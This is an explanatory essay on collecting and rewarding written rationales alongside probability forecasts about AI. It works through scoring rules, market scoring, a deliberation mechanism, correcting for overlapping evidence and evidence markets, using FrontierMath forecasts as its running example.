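# Eliciting and Rewarding Reasons Alongside Probabilities in AI Forecasting

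## Probabilities, reasons and three ways of collecting forecasts

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, that states how likely someone thinks an event is. Weather services and economists have issued such forecasts for decades. People now make many about artificial intelligence (AI), such as what score a model will reach on a test, how much electricity data centres will use, or how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. A forecaster's rationale is a written account of the evidence, assumptions and inference behind the number. Many systems for collecting forecasts reward only the number, and either make the rationale optional or have no place for it.

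That matters because a rationale contains useful information that is missing from the probability, as a single question about AI can show.

### What 23% leaves out

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains it and sorts the problems into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025) let people bet on whether any model would score at least 90% by 31 December 2026. In May 2026, when the best overall score was about 52%, the price implied a 23% chance.

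Someone who sees that 23% cannot tell what the bettors had read, what base rate they started from (for example, how often earlier benchmarks went from half solved to nearly solved in eight months), what they assumed about the test, or what news would change their minds.

Assumptions about the test mattered a great deal. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of the official answers are wrong, a flawless mathematician would score about 67%, and nobody could reach 90% until someone repairs the test. Suppose two bettors both say 23%. The first doubts that models can do the mathematics, while the second thinks they can but doubts that Epoch AI will repair the test by December. News of a repair should barely change the first bettor's forecast but should raise the second's far above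 50%.

On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In May, prices on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had implied a 16% chance of a Tier 4 score of 80% or more by the end of the year (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). In mid-June, another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance at about 99%. Some of the rise may reflect the corrected answers and some may reflect stronger models, but the prices alone don't show how much each contributed. In September, OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

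Even brief reasons help readers judge a forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 293 people forecast an earlier version of the question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and the answer was No. The page lists a few factors that bore on the forecasts, including that the benchmark's error rate "is probably 10%" and that the test does not allow tool use. Anybody can check such claims. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems, and its published method lets models write and run Python code. A forecaster who leaned towards No on those grounds got the outcome right but at least one of the facts badly wrong, which the probability alone would not have shown.

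### How to score a number

The standard tools for rewarding forecasters need only a probability and an outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not.

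Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance, for example, expects a better score from submitting 80% than from submitting a higher or lower number.

| Number submitted | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
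|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

The expected figures weight the two outcomes at 80% and 20%, and the honest forecast does best in both columns. For the Brier score, if a forecaster believes p and submits q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is a penalty for misreporting that disappears only when q = p. This result depends on squaring the error. Under a rule that used the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 0.8 would expect to lose 0.32 by saying 0.8 and only 0.20 by saying 1.0, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

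Even with a proper score, the prize structure can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, Niall MacKay (2025), a mathematician at the University of York, points out that a winner-takes-all prize gives people in second or third place a motive to submit extreme forecasts near the end and hope for luck, while the leader has a motive to be cautious. When MacKay was ahead with a few games to go in his department's 2010 football forecasting tournament, he replaced his own estimates with more cautious ones so that he could not lose. A bonus that starts at some threshold score has the same defect. To preserve the incentive for honest forecasts, the reward has to rise in direct proportion to the score.

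The other difficulty is that a worse forecaster can win by luck. MacKay compares a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off with an imaginary rival who knows the true probabilities, on questions that are close to coin tosses. The worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. A tournament therefore needs a lot of questions before its ranking is informative.

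### Paying for improvement

A Brier or log score rewards each person separately, so ten people whose forecasts reflect the same well-known fact can all be paid for it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, which pay only for what a forecast adds. There is one current probability, and anyone may change it. Whoever changes it is paid the new report's score and agrees to pay the previous reporter the old report's score (Hanson, 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*). The net payment is therefore the difference between the new score and the old one.

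Suppose a log rule pays $100 per unit of score and the current probability is 0.23. Alice moves it to 0.50, and Bob then moves it to 0.80. If the event happens, Alice receives 100 × ln(0.50/0.23), about $78, and Bob receives 100 × ln(0.80/0.50), about $47. If it does not happen, Alice pays about $43 and Bob, who moved the probability further in the wrong direction, pays about $92. The intermediate steps cancel, so the sponsor's total payment, about $125 if the event happens, depends only on the first and last reports, however many people take part. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) presents the device as attractive because it works as an ordinary scoring rule when one person takes part and as an automated market maker, always ready to trade, when many do.

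Alice earns her $78 for moving the probability, whether she had a detailed argument, a vague hunch or a leaked document, and she does not need to tell Bob which. A participant whose evidence supports the existing 0.23 earns nothing, even if that evidence is excellent, because they have no change to make.

### Markets, tournaments and panels

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens, and people read the price as a probability. On Polymarket, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and holders can sell at any time before then. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% and can buy at 23 cents expects to gain 17 cents a share, and such purchases push the price up until nobody wants to trade further. These prices have a decent record. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets on US presidential elections, which beat major opinion polls in 451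 of 591 comparisons. A trader submits an order, which consists of a side and an amount of money. The market doesn't collect a rationale or even the trader's own probability, which an observer can only guess at from the trade.

In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities on many questions, which they can usually revise, and the organisers rank everyone by accuracy once the answers are in. The questions have to be exact. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), about a test called Humanity's Last Exam, specifies the web dashboard that will settle the question and the hour at which the organisers will read it. Tournaments also identify superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding accuracy records in earlier tournaments. Participants must give a number and may add a comment, but often don't. Fourteen people in a student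 tournament answered Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025). Their combined forecast was 18%, the answer was No, and the Brier score was a respectable 0.03. The question has no comments, so readers can't tell what the fourteen knew about FrontierMath in March 2025.

Expert elicitation puts a structured set of questions to a chosen group of specialists. The main example for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy; the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. Sixty superforecasters also answer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A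 commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, noted that each question comes with a prompt for a rationale. Some elicitations also use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see anonymous feedback on the group's answers, and can then revise their own. In Delphi, reasons can influence the final forecast because participants can respond to each other's arguments before the organisers fix the number.

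### What anyone would want a rationale for

People have different purposes in asking for reasons alongside probabilities, and a rationale that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

Some want a more accurate aggregate, the single forecast that results from combining several. Simple averaging already improves accuracy without any reasons. As MacKay explains, the shape of proper scores means that a group's average forecast scores better than its members do on average. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.6 and 1.0 receive squared-error penalties of 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08, while their mean, 0.8, receives a penalty of 0.04. Reasons have to improve on this, for instance by revealing that several forecasters relied on the same evidence, which a simple average counts more than once.

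Others want a record that they can inspect before acting on a forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that a bare figure such as 42% frustrates readers, and that policymakers want to know what to do now. The same record also helps people investigate why a forecast was wrong. In a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the 33 written rationales to see whether respondents had misread the question as asking about total revenue for the year. Nine referred explicitly to annualised revenue, two were clearly about the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. This is weak evidence against a misreading, and the rationales are a fair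 sample of what people write when they aren't rewarded for being specific.

A rationale can also explain why people disagree. Forecasters call a subsidiary question a crux if its answer would change someone's forecast on the main question. In an example with invented numbers, Karger and colleagues put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. The result of a baseball championship leaves the chance at 15% either way. Agreement on a number can also hide a crux. Epoch AI observes that two people may expect the same benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when AI will match human workers, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

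Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster can be right about an event for the wrong reasons, or wrong about the event but right about the forces behind it. An organiser who selects rationales by the accuracy of the attached probabilities will therefore sometimes pick the wrong ones, and more often when accuracy is measured on few outcomes.

### Why AI is a hard case for scoring

Scoring rules need outcomes, and the AI outcomes people care about most are a long way off. Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may not bear on policy. (A question resolves when someone rules, by stated criteria, on how it turned out.) One response is to score people against other people's judgments rather than events. LEAP did something like this with its broad scenarios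 of AI progress, by asking what share of the panel will choose each scenario in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) objects that an answer about the panel's future opinions is not a probability of the scenario. That seems right, but it leaves open what else LEAP could have asked and still scored by 2030.

AI forecasters also have few close precedents. Election forecasters can count past elections, but there is no comparable record of machines overtaking human researchers. Scores are little help in judging forecasts of the rare disasters at the centre of the AI risk debate. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001. That difference is far too small to distinguish from luck, though the two forecasts might justify very different policies. Short-run questions about AI don't fully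 make up for this. Epoch AI notes that results on the main benchmarks rise and fall together, so a dozen questions about one year's scores test skill much less than a dozen independent questions would.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. A prediction market gave a 16% chance of a score reaching 80% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and about four months later the reported score was 98%. Once a benchmark saturates, forecasters need a new one, which has no history to extrapolate from.

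How a question should resolve can be disputed. One Manifold question on FrontierMath accepts an updated version of comparable difficulty, whereas Manifold's *Will an AI achieve 80% performance* counts only the original benchmark, and Polymarket's rules mention neither tier nor version. The model can also change. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had measured OpenAI's o3 model at about 10% on FrontierMath, while the survey of 2025 forecasts had used 24% as the score after o3's announcement. OpenAI had first submitted a prerelease version, and the set of problems had changed since. Somebody has to rule on such cases, and at the betting exchange Kalshi a staff member with good judgment does it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

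Some forecasting questions are never resolved. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, a question with 143 forecasters. Without an outcome, researchers can't score the probabilities, though they can still check written claims about error rates or the pace of new models.

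## Theory: when reasons add information that probabilities leave out

Even when every forecaster is honest and reasons well, their probabilities can leave out how much their evidence overlaps, which an aggregate needs to take into account. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, look for evidence, and each report 80%. In odds, each moved from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so each found evidence that multiplied the odds by four. If they found three different things that are independent given the outcome, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. If all three read the same report, the right aggregate is 80%, because the evidence should count only once. If two read the report and the third found something separate, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%.

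The probabilities are the same in every case, so no formula that uses only the probabilities can distinguish the cases. One sentence from each forecaster about what they read would be enough to distinguish them.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If one is drawn at random, flipped, and lands heads, an observer should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two observers both say 2/3 because they watched the same flip, the right aggregate is 2/3. If they watched separate flips of that coin, it is 4/5. Without an assumption about how much the observers' information overlaps, neither aggregate is better than the other.

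Overlapping evidence is probably common in AI forecasting, since people who follow the field read the same benchmark announcements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) adds that many forecasters may now privately consult the same AI model.

### A model of shared and private evidence

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models this problem mathematically. It treats evidence as small independent pieces, each held by a particular group of experts. For example, expert 4 alone might hold one piece, while experts 1, 2 and 4 all hold another. An expert's signal is the sum of the pieces they hold, and their probability reflects only that sum. A rationale breaks the sum into its pieces, so later readers can compare it with earlier rationales and count each piece once. A single rationale doesn't help with this, because readers have nothing to compare it with.

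The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that independent evidence adds instead of multiplying. It has three parameters:

- **Tau (τ)** is how far one expert's evidence moves the log-odds towards the truth on average.
- **Rho (ρ)** is the share of their evidence that any two experts have in common, from 0 to 1.
- **Alpha (α)** sets how quickly further experts run out of new evidence. When it is close to 0, all the overlap is a common core, as if everyone had read one report and then done their own interviews, and each new expert adds about as much as the last. When it is 1, each expert's new evidence is smaller than the previous expert's by a factor of 1 − ρ.

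Experts report one at a time and see all earlier reports. Without rationales, expert t does best by adding up the log-odds shifts of all t experts and dividing the sum by 1 + (t − 1)ρ. For the three forecasts of 80%, with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 2. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so 64 to 1 becomes 8 to 1, or 89%. On average, t experts together move the log-odds by tτ / (1 + (t − 1)ρ).

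With rationales, nobody needs a divisor, because each expert adds only what is new. The first expert contributes τ on average, and each later expert contributes τ(1 − ρ) raised to the power 1 + (t − 2)α, where the power applies only to (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, α = 1 and three experts, the average shift is 1.5τ without rationales and τ + 0.5τ + 0.25τ = 1.75τ with them. The formulas give these values for larger groups:

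| Experts (ρ = 0.5) | Without rationales | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00τ | 1.00τ | 1.00τ |
| 3 | 1.50τ | 1.75τ | 1.85τ |
| 5 | 1.67τ | 1.94τ | 2.28τ |
| 10 | 1.82τ | 2.00τ | 2.63τ |
| No limit | 2.00τ | 2.00τ | 2.71τ |

When α = 1, both methods approach 2τ as experts are added, and rationales only reduce the number needed to get close. Three experts with rationales reach 1.75τ, which takes seven without them. When α is smaller, a gap remains however many experts are added. Each new expert brings new evidence, but without rationales nobody can separate it from the common core, and any error in the core stays in the aggregate. With τ = 1 and a starting point of 50%, log-odds of 1.5 and 1.75 correspond to 82% and 85%, and the two limits in the α = 0.5 case correspond to 88% and 94%.

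Statisticians use t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ) to calculate the effective number of independent estimates in a group of t estimates with correlation ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to work by Kish in 1965. With ρ = 0.5, a crowd of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent forecasters.

This comparison sets a high bar for rationales, because the reader who sees only probabilities knows ρ exactly and applies Bayes' rule without error. A plain average of the log-odds would shift by only 1τ. For three experts, knowing the amount of overlap gains 0.5τ over averaging, and reading the rationales gains another 0.25τ. Real aggregators don't know ρ, so rationales might be worth more to them than the table suggests. But a good estimate of ρ would capture much of the benefit without any rationales. When ρ is 0 or 1, rationales add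 nothing, because the overlap is either absent or complete.

### Paying for the rationale

An expert's own rationale doesn't improve that expert's forecast. It helps later readers, and it takes effort to write, so an expert who cares only about their own pay has no reason to write one. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a payment scheme, which they call a deliberation mechanism, to change that:

1. An organiser appoints a supervisor, who reads the experts' reports and keeps a running forecast. The supervisor has no evidence of their own.
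2. Experts arrive one at a time and read everything so far. Each submits a probability and, if they choose to make the effort, a rationale.
3. After each report, the supervisor updates the running forecast and sends it to the organiser.
4. Once the outcome is known, the organiser pays the supervisor the log score of every forecast along the way, minus the score of the starting forecast.
5. The organiser pays each expert for the improvement in the supervisor's log score that followed their report. This is Hanson's market scoring rule, except that the supervisor's forecast takes the place of the expert's own.

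Under these rules alone, experts would not write any rationales. A trusted expert who reports 80% has already taken all the earlier reports into account, so the supervisor can do no better than adopt 80%. The supervisor would do that with or without an explanation, and the expert would be paid the same. Experts therefore don't explain their forecasts, which makes later forecasts worse. This lowers the supervisor's pay, which depends on accuracy at every step.

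The solution is for the supervisor to announce in advance that they will ignore any report without a rationale. If an expert reports only a probability of 80%, the running forecast and the score do not change, so the expert earns nothing.

The organiser must then pay enough to make writing a rationale worthwhile. Suppose an expert moves the supervisor from 50% to 80%, the same move Bob made in the earlier market example. If the expert believes 80%, they expect to gain about 0.19 units of log score. If the rationale takes $20 worth of effort, the organiser has to pay more than about $104 per unit. (Srinivasan and colleagues average over all the evidence the expert might have, but the principle is the same.) The required rate rises steeply for later experts. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 1, the tenth expert has 1/512 as much new evidence as the first, and covering the same $20 would take a rate more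 than 500 times as high, so an organiser would sensibly stop asking long before then.

Under these conditions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that giving honest forecasts and rationales is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own behaviour.

### Weak points of the scheme

The proof shows that experts who misstate their probability expect to lose money, but they can misstate their reasons without loss if the false reasons would justify the same probability and take no more effort. Srinivasan and colleagues call the equilibrium "weakly truthful" for rationales. For example, an expert whose 80% forecast rests on a conversation with a lab employee could instead cite a public report of equal weight. The supervisor would still move to 80%, but a later expert who had read the report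 would discount the forecast, even though it rested on evidence that was new to them. The problem is probably worse in practice, because a generic argument is usually easier to write than an accurate account of one's own thinking.

They propose to repair this by also paying each expert a share of the supervisor's later scores. A false rationale would then cost the expert money, because it makes later aggregation worse. They describe this in a short paragraph without working out the details. One gap is that an expert who knows they are the last to report has no later scores to protect.

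The commitment to ignore probabilities given without reasons is also hard to keep. If a trusted expert gives an unexplained 80%, the supervisor will believe it and expect a better score from using it. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a separate supervisor partly because an organiser might not be able to commit credibly, but a supervisor whose pay depends on accuracy has the same incentive to break the commitment. An organiser could enforce the rule with a form that rejects a number without text, though some people would type filler.

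The *Tell Me Why* model assumes that all signals follow normal distributions, that the evidence of every pair of experts overlaps to the same degree, and that everyone knows ρ and α. It also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior probability and fully understands every rationale. Of these assumptions, the common prior matters most for AI, where people often read the same evidence and disagree about what it implies, for example whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work. *Evidence Markets* (2026), which proposes trading in evidence itself, makes the general point that a trader can interpret information already in the market differently from other traders. That can't happen in the *Tell Me Why* model, because two people with the same evidence always have the same probability.

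Reading rationales also takes time. For large groups, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a tree in which local supervisors each summarise a small group's rationales for a supervisor above them. They also mention a variant that needs no outcome and the possibility of using language models as supervisors. The paper shows that such a scheme could work among ideal reasoners, but it reports no experiments and leaves open whether the scheme would work with real ones.

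### When exchanging probabilities is enough

Older theory suggests that ideal reasoners may not need rationales. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes the standard case, in which Alice and Bob share a prior but have different private information. Alice states her probability, Bob updates on it and states his, and they continue taking turns. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two such people's probabilities are common knowledge, the probabilities must be equal. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that the exchange ends after finitely many messages, and in 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

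But Alice and Bob can agree and still be badly wrong. Suppose each privately flips a fair coin, and the event is that the two coins land differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the event, so both say 50% and agree immediately. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. They prove that it cannot arise when the private information is independent given the outcome, so people who agree in that case have pooled everything relevant. The result also appears in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014).

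Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, extend the guarantee to substitutes, which are pieces of information that are each worth less to somebody who already has the other. The two coins are the opposite, complements, because each is worthless without the other. Complements also cause trouble in markets, because traders under a market scoring rule do best to reveal them as late as possible, while revealing substitutes as early as possible. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed this in 2010, and Kong and Schoenebeck re-derive it.

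Overlapping information can defeat an exchange of probabilities when people don't know where the overlap is. Overlap alone is not the problem, since two people with exactly the same information are an extreme example of substitutes. Suppose Ana has read a report that doubles the odds and done an interview that triples them, so from even odds she reaches 6 to 1. Ben has read the same report and has data that quadruple the odds, so he reaches 8 to 1. The right aggregate is 2 × 3 × 4, or 24 to 1. If Ben knows that Ana read the report, he can divide her 6 by 2 and multiply his own 8 by the remaining 3 to get 24 without any explanation from her. If he doesn't know, he might multiply 6 by 8 and get 48 to 1. The agreement theorems assume that each person knows what kinds of information the other could have and how it would affect their probability. Srinivasan and colleagues drop the assumption that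 people can see where their evidence overlaps, which is why rationales are valuable in their setting.

Ana therefore doesn't need to write an argument. A list of her sources is enough, as long as Ben can judge what each one is worth. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. In their system, language models exchange rationales with citations, because a probability alone can't show which documents are behind a disagreement. Most of the system's gains disappear when every model reads the same documents.

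*Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example of how experts can fail to combine their evidence when they don't know each other's sources. A hypothesis and two rival explanations each start at a probability of 1/3. One expert has privately ruled out one rival, and another expert has ruled out the other, so together they could prove the hypothesis. Each reports 1/2. The organiser publishes the reports, and everyone can infer that each expert has eliminated a third of the possibilities, but not which third. If the experts believe they eliminated different things, the next round of reports gives the correct answer of 100%. If they wrongly believe they eliminated the same thing, everyone stays at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle on about 69%.

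The FrontierMath question from May 2026 had a similar structure. A score of 90% needed both a capable enough model and a repaired test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each had an independent 48% chance, so the chance of both was 23%. A forecaster who learns that either one is certain raises their forecast to 48%. Two reports of 48% could therefore mean that the right answer is 48%, if both forecasters learned the same fact, or 100%, if each learned a different one.

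### Correcting for overlap without reading anything

Organisers who collect only probabilities have some ways to correct for overlap. The most common is extremizing, which means moving the average forecast further from 50%, or from a known prior. They do this because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If several people have each moved from 50% to 70% on different grounds, someone who knew all of those grounds would go above 70%.

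The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues estimate this overlap from the forecasts themselves, assuming that better-informed people give more extreme probabilities and people with the same information give similar ones. They tested the method on 44 superforecasters who answered 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Their method had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the plain average and 0.152 for a constant forecast at the overall frequency of the events. This is a useful gain from probabilities alone, though it comes from one modest set of questions. They also observe that teams of superforecasters often need little extremizing because the members have already shared what they know. In the opening example, the method would treat three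 identical forecasts of 80% as a sign of shared evidence, even if they came from three separate findings of equal strength.

A fixed amount of extremizing does worse as the group grows. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) analyses forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. In one example, the historical average is 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average about 1.3%. If the models all used the same information, this average should be left unchanged. In an idealised case where each used separate information, the right response is to triple the average's distance from 3%, which gives −2%. Someone who doesn't know which case applies can multiply the distance by 1.5 and forecast 0.5%. By the paper's formula, this compromise achieves at most 75% of the possible improvement over the historical average with three experts, and the best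 compromise for ten experts achieves at most 33%.

A long track record can reveal more. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which two experts forecast a daily event and are both calibrated, so when either says 1/3, the event happens a third of the time. One expert says 1/3 for the first two thirds of the period and 2/3 after that. The other says 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. Both can be calibrated only if the event never happens in the middle third, when both say 1/3. In general, though, calibration narrows down the right aggregate but doesn't fully determine it, and one-off questions about AI have no such track record.

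Another approach, used in Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), is to ask each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the average of everyone else's. People predict others mainly from what they think is shared, so the gap between the two answers indicates how much private information there is. Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* found in three experiments that a simple version could significantly beat the crowd average. The formula in *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) is three times the average estimate minus twice the average prediction of others.

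This second number separates the two main cases in the opening example. Forecasters who know they all read the same report expect the others to say 80%, and the formula gives 3 × 80 − 2 × 80 = 80%. Now suppose each has separate evidence that points to the correct answer 80% of the time. Each should expect the others to average about 61%, since some of them may have found opposing evidence. The formula then gives 118%, which is impossible as a probability but clearly indicates that the answer is far above 80%. The method relies on forecasters having a fair idea of what the others know, and it doesn't let anyone check whether the report was any good.

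The method may also work less well for AI models than for people. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) study a related rule in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which picks whichever answer is more popular than respondents predicted. This rule can find the correct answer when most people in a crowd are wrong. For panels of language models, they prove that, under their assumptions, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger with this rule than with a simple majority vote. They attribute this to the models having less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits, and they get better results from an inverted version.

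## Theory: paying for evidence, with or without an outcome to score against

The deliberation mechanism pays experts for a probability only if they explain it. *Evidence Markets*, by Safwan Hossain and colleagues, proposes a scheme in which traders may submit a probability, evidence, or both, and can earn money from each. Someone with a useful document but no opinion can take part, and so can someone with a hunch they can't explain.

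### How an evidence market pays

The scheme modifies Hanson's log rule, which pays β × ln(q₁/q₀) to a trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from q₀ to q₁. The number β, called the liquidity parameter, was $100 when Alice and Bob traded. In an evidence market, β falls whenever somebody submits evidence that passes a quality check. A trader whose evidence lowers it from β₀ to β₁ receives β₁ ln q₁ − β₀ ln q₀. Adding and subtracting β₀ ln q₁ splits this into two parts:

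β₀ ln(q₁/q₀) + (β₀ − β₁) × (−ln q₁)

The first part is the ordinary payment for changing the probability. The second part pays for the evidence, and it can't be negative because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

The expected payment is the average payment over the outcomes, weighted by the trader's own probabilities. Its first part is β₀ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and is zero if nothing changed. Its second part is the fall in β times the entropy of the new probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is ln 2 (about 0.69) at 50/50 and zero at certainty.

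In these examples the evidence lowers β from 100 to 90, and the trader believes the new price:

| Price before and after | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected, for the price change | Expected, for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, unchanged | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 95%, unchanged | 0.5 | 30.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 23% to 50% | 84.6 | −36.2 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| 95% to 50% | −57.3 | 237.2 | 83.0 | 6.9 |

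A trader who finds the market at 50/50 and leaves it there earns 10 ln 2, about 6.9, whatever the outcome. At 95/5, the same fall in β earns the trader only 2.0 on average. The payment is smaller even though evidence against a confident consensus can be the most valuable kind, but a trader with such evidence can also profit by trading on it. If the evidence justifies 50%, moving the price there from 95% earns an expected 83, with or without disclosure.

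The sponsor of a yes-or-no market that opens at 50/50 with β at 100 can lose at most 100 ln 2, about 69, however much evidence arrives. Later traders bear much of the cost of the evidence payments, because their earnings shrink as β falls. When β is 90, someone who correctly moves the price from 50% to 80% earns 42 instead of 47.

Hossain and colleagues prove that when an outside event settles the question, a trader does best to submit all their evidence and their true probability, whatever anyone else does. They also show how to run the scheme as an automated market maker that sells shares, but in this version a lower β pushes the price away from 50% if the number of shares stays fixed. When evidence lowers β from 100 to 90, a price of 80% rises to about 82%, even if that evidence suggests the event won't happen. Somebody then has to trade the price back down.

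### Judges, fabrication and secrecy

The proof assumes that the quality check works. For questions that an outside event will settle, Hossain and colleagues propose asking a language model for its probability before and after it reads a submission, and giving credit for the divergence between the two. A move from 50% to 80% earns 0.19 units of credit. The researchers argue that irrelevant, duplicate or false material would earn none, because it would not change a competent model's probability.

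A model with broad knowledge might well spot a false claim about a published benchmark, but it can't check an invented conversation with a lab employee. If the invention passes, the contributor can collect the evidence payment without risk by leaving the price alone, so the guarantee that attracts cautious contributors also attracts fraudulent ones. Evidence that fails the check earns nothing but carries no penalty, although the paper suggests that a deposit might help. Evidence also earns credit whichever way it moves the judge. A fabrication that moves the judge from 50% to 80% earns credit, and so does a rebuttal that moves it back, so one person with two accounts could collect for both.

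Traders may also have reason to keep evidence secret, because the proof only covers a single visit by each trader. On a single visit, a trader loses nothing by disclosing evidence, since they can set the price to their own belief at the same moment. A trader who can return may do better to wait. In the earlier example of two privately flipped coins, the event is that they land differently. If Alice reveals her coin, the judge stays at 50% and she earns nothing. Bob then knows the answer and can earn up to 69 by moving the price almost to 0% or 100%. Each of them would therefore prefer the other to go first. Evidence may also be worth money in other markets. A leaked benchmark score could be useful in a dozen markets, and a trader who reveals it in one reveals it to all of them. Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* makes a related complaint about Metaculus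 tournaments, where prizes for the top few places discourage people from sharing information.

Returning traders also have a motive to block other people's evidence, because each accepted piece lowers β and therefore their later profits. This is one reason Hossain and colleagues use a language model as judge instead of asking traders to check each other. They leave open how to account for the cost of finding evidence, which they treat as zero, and how to run the scheme on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders deal with each other through an order book.

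### Letting the evidence settle the question

For some questions, no outside event will ever provide an answer. The main example in *Evidence Markets* is which of several language models is best at a particular task. Here, a piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and each model's score is the share of questions it gets right. When K questions have accumulated, the organiser draws the winner at random, with each model's chance proportional to exp(score/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the draw more even, so the scores matter less.

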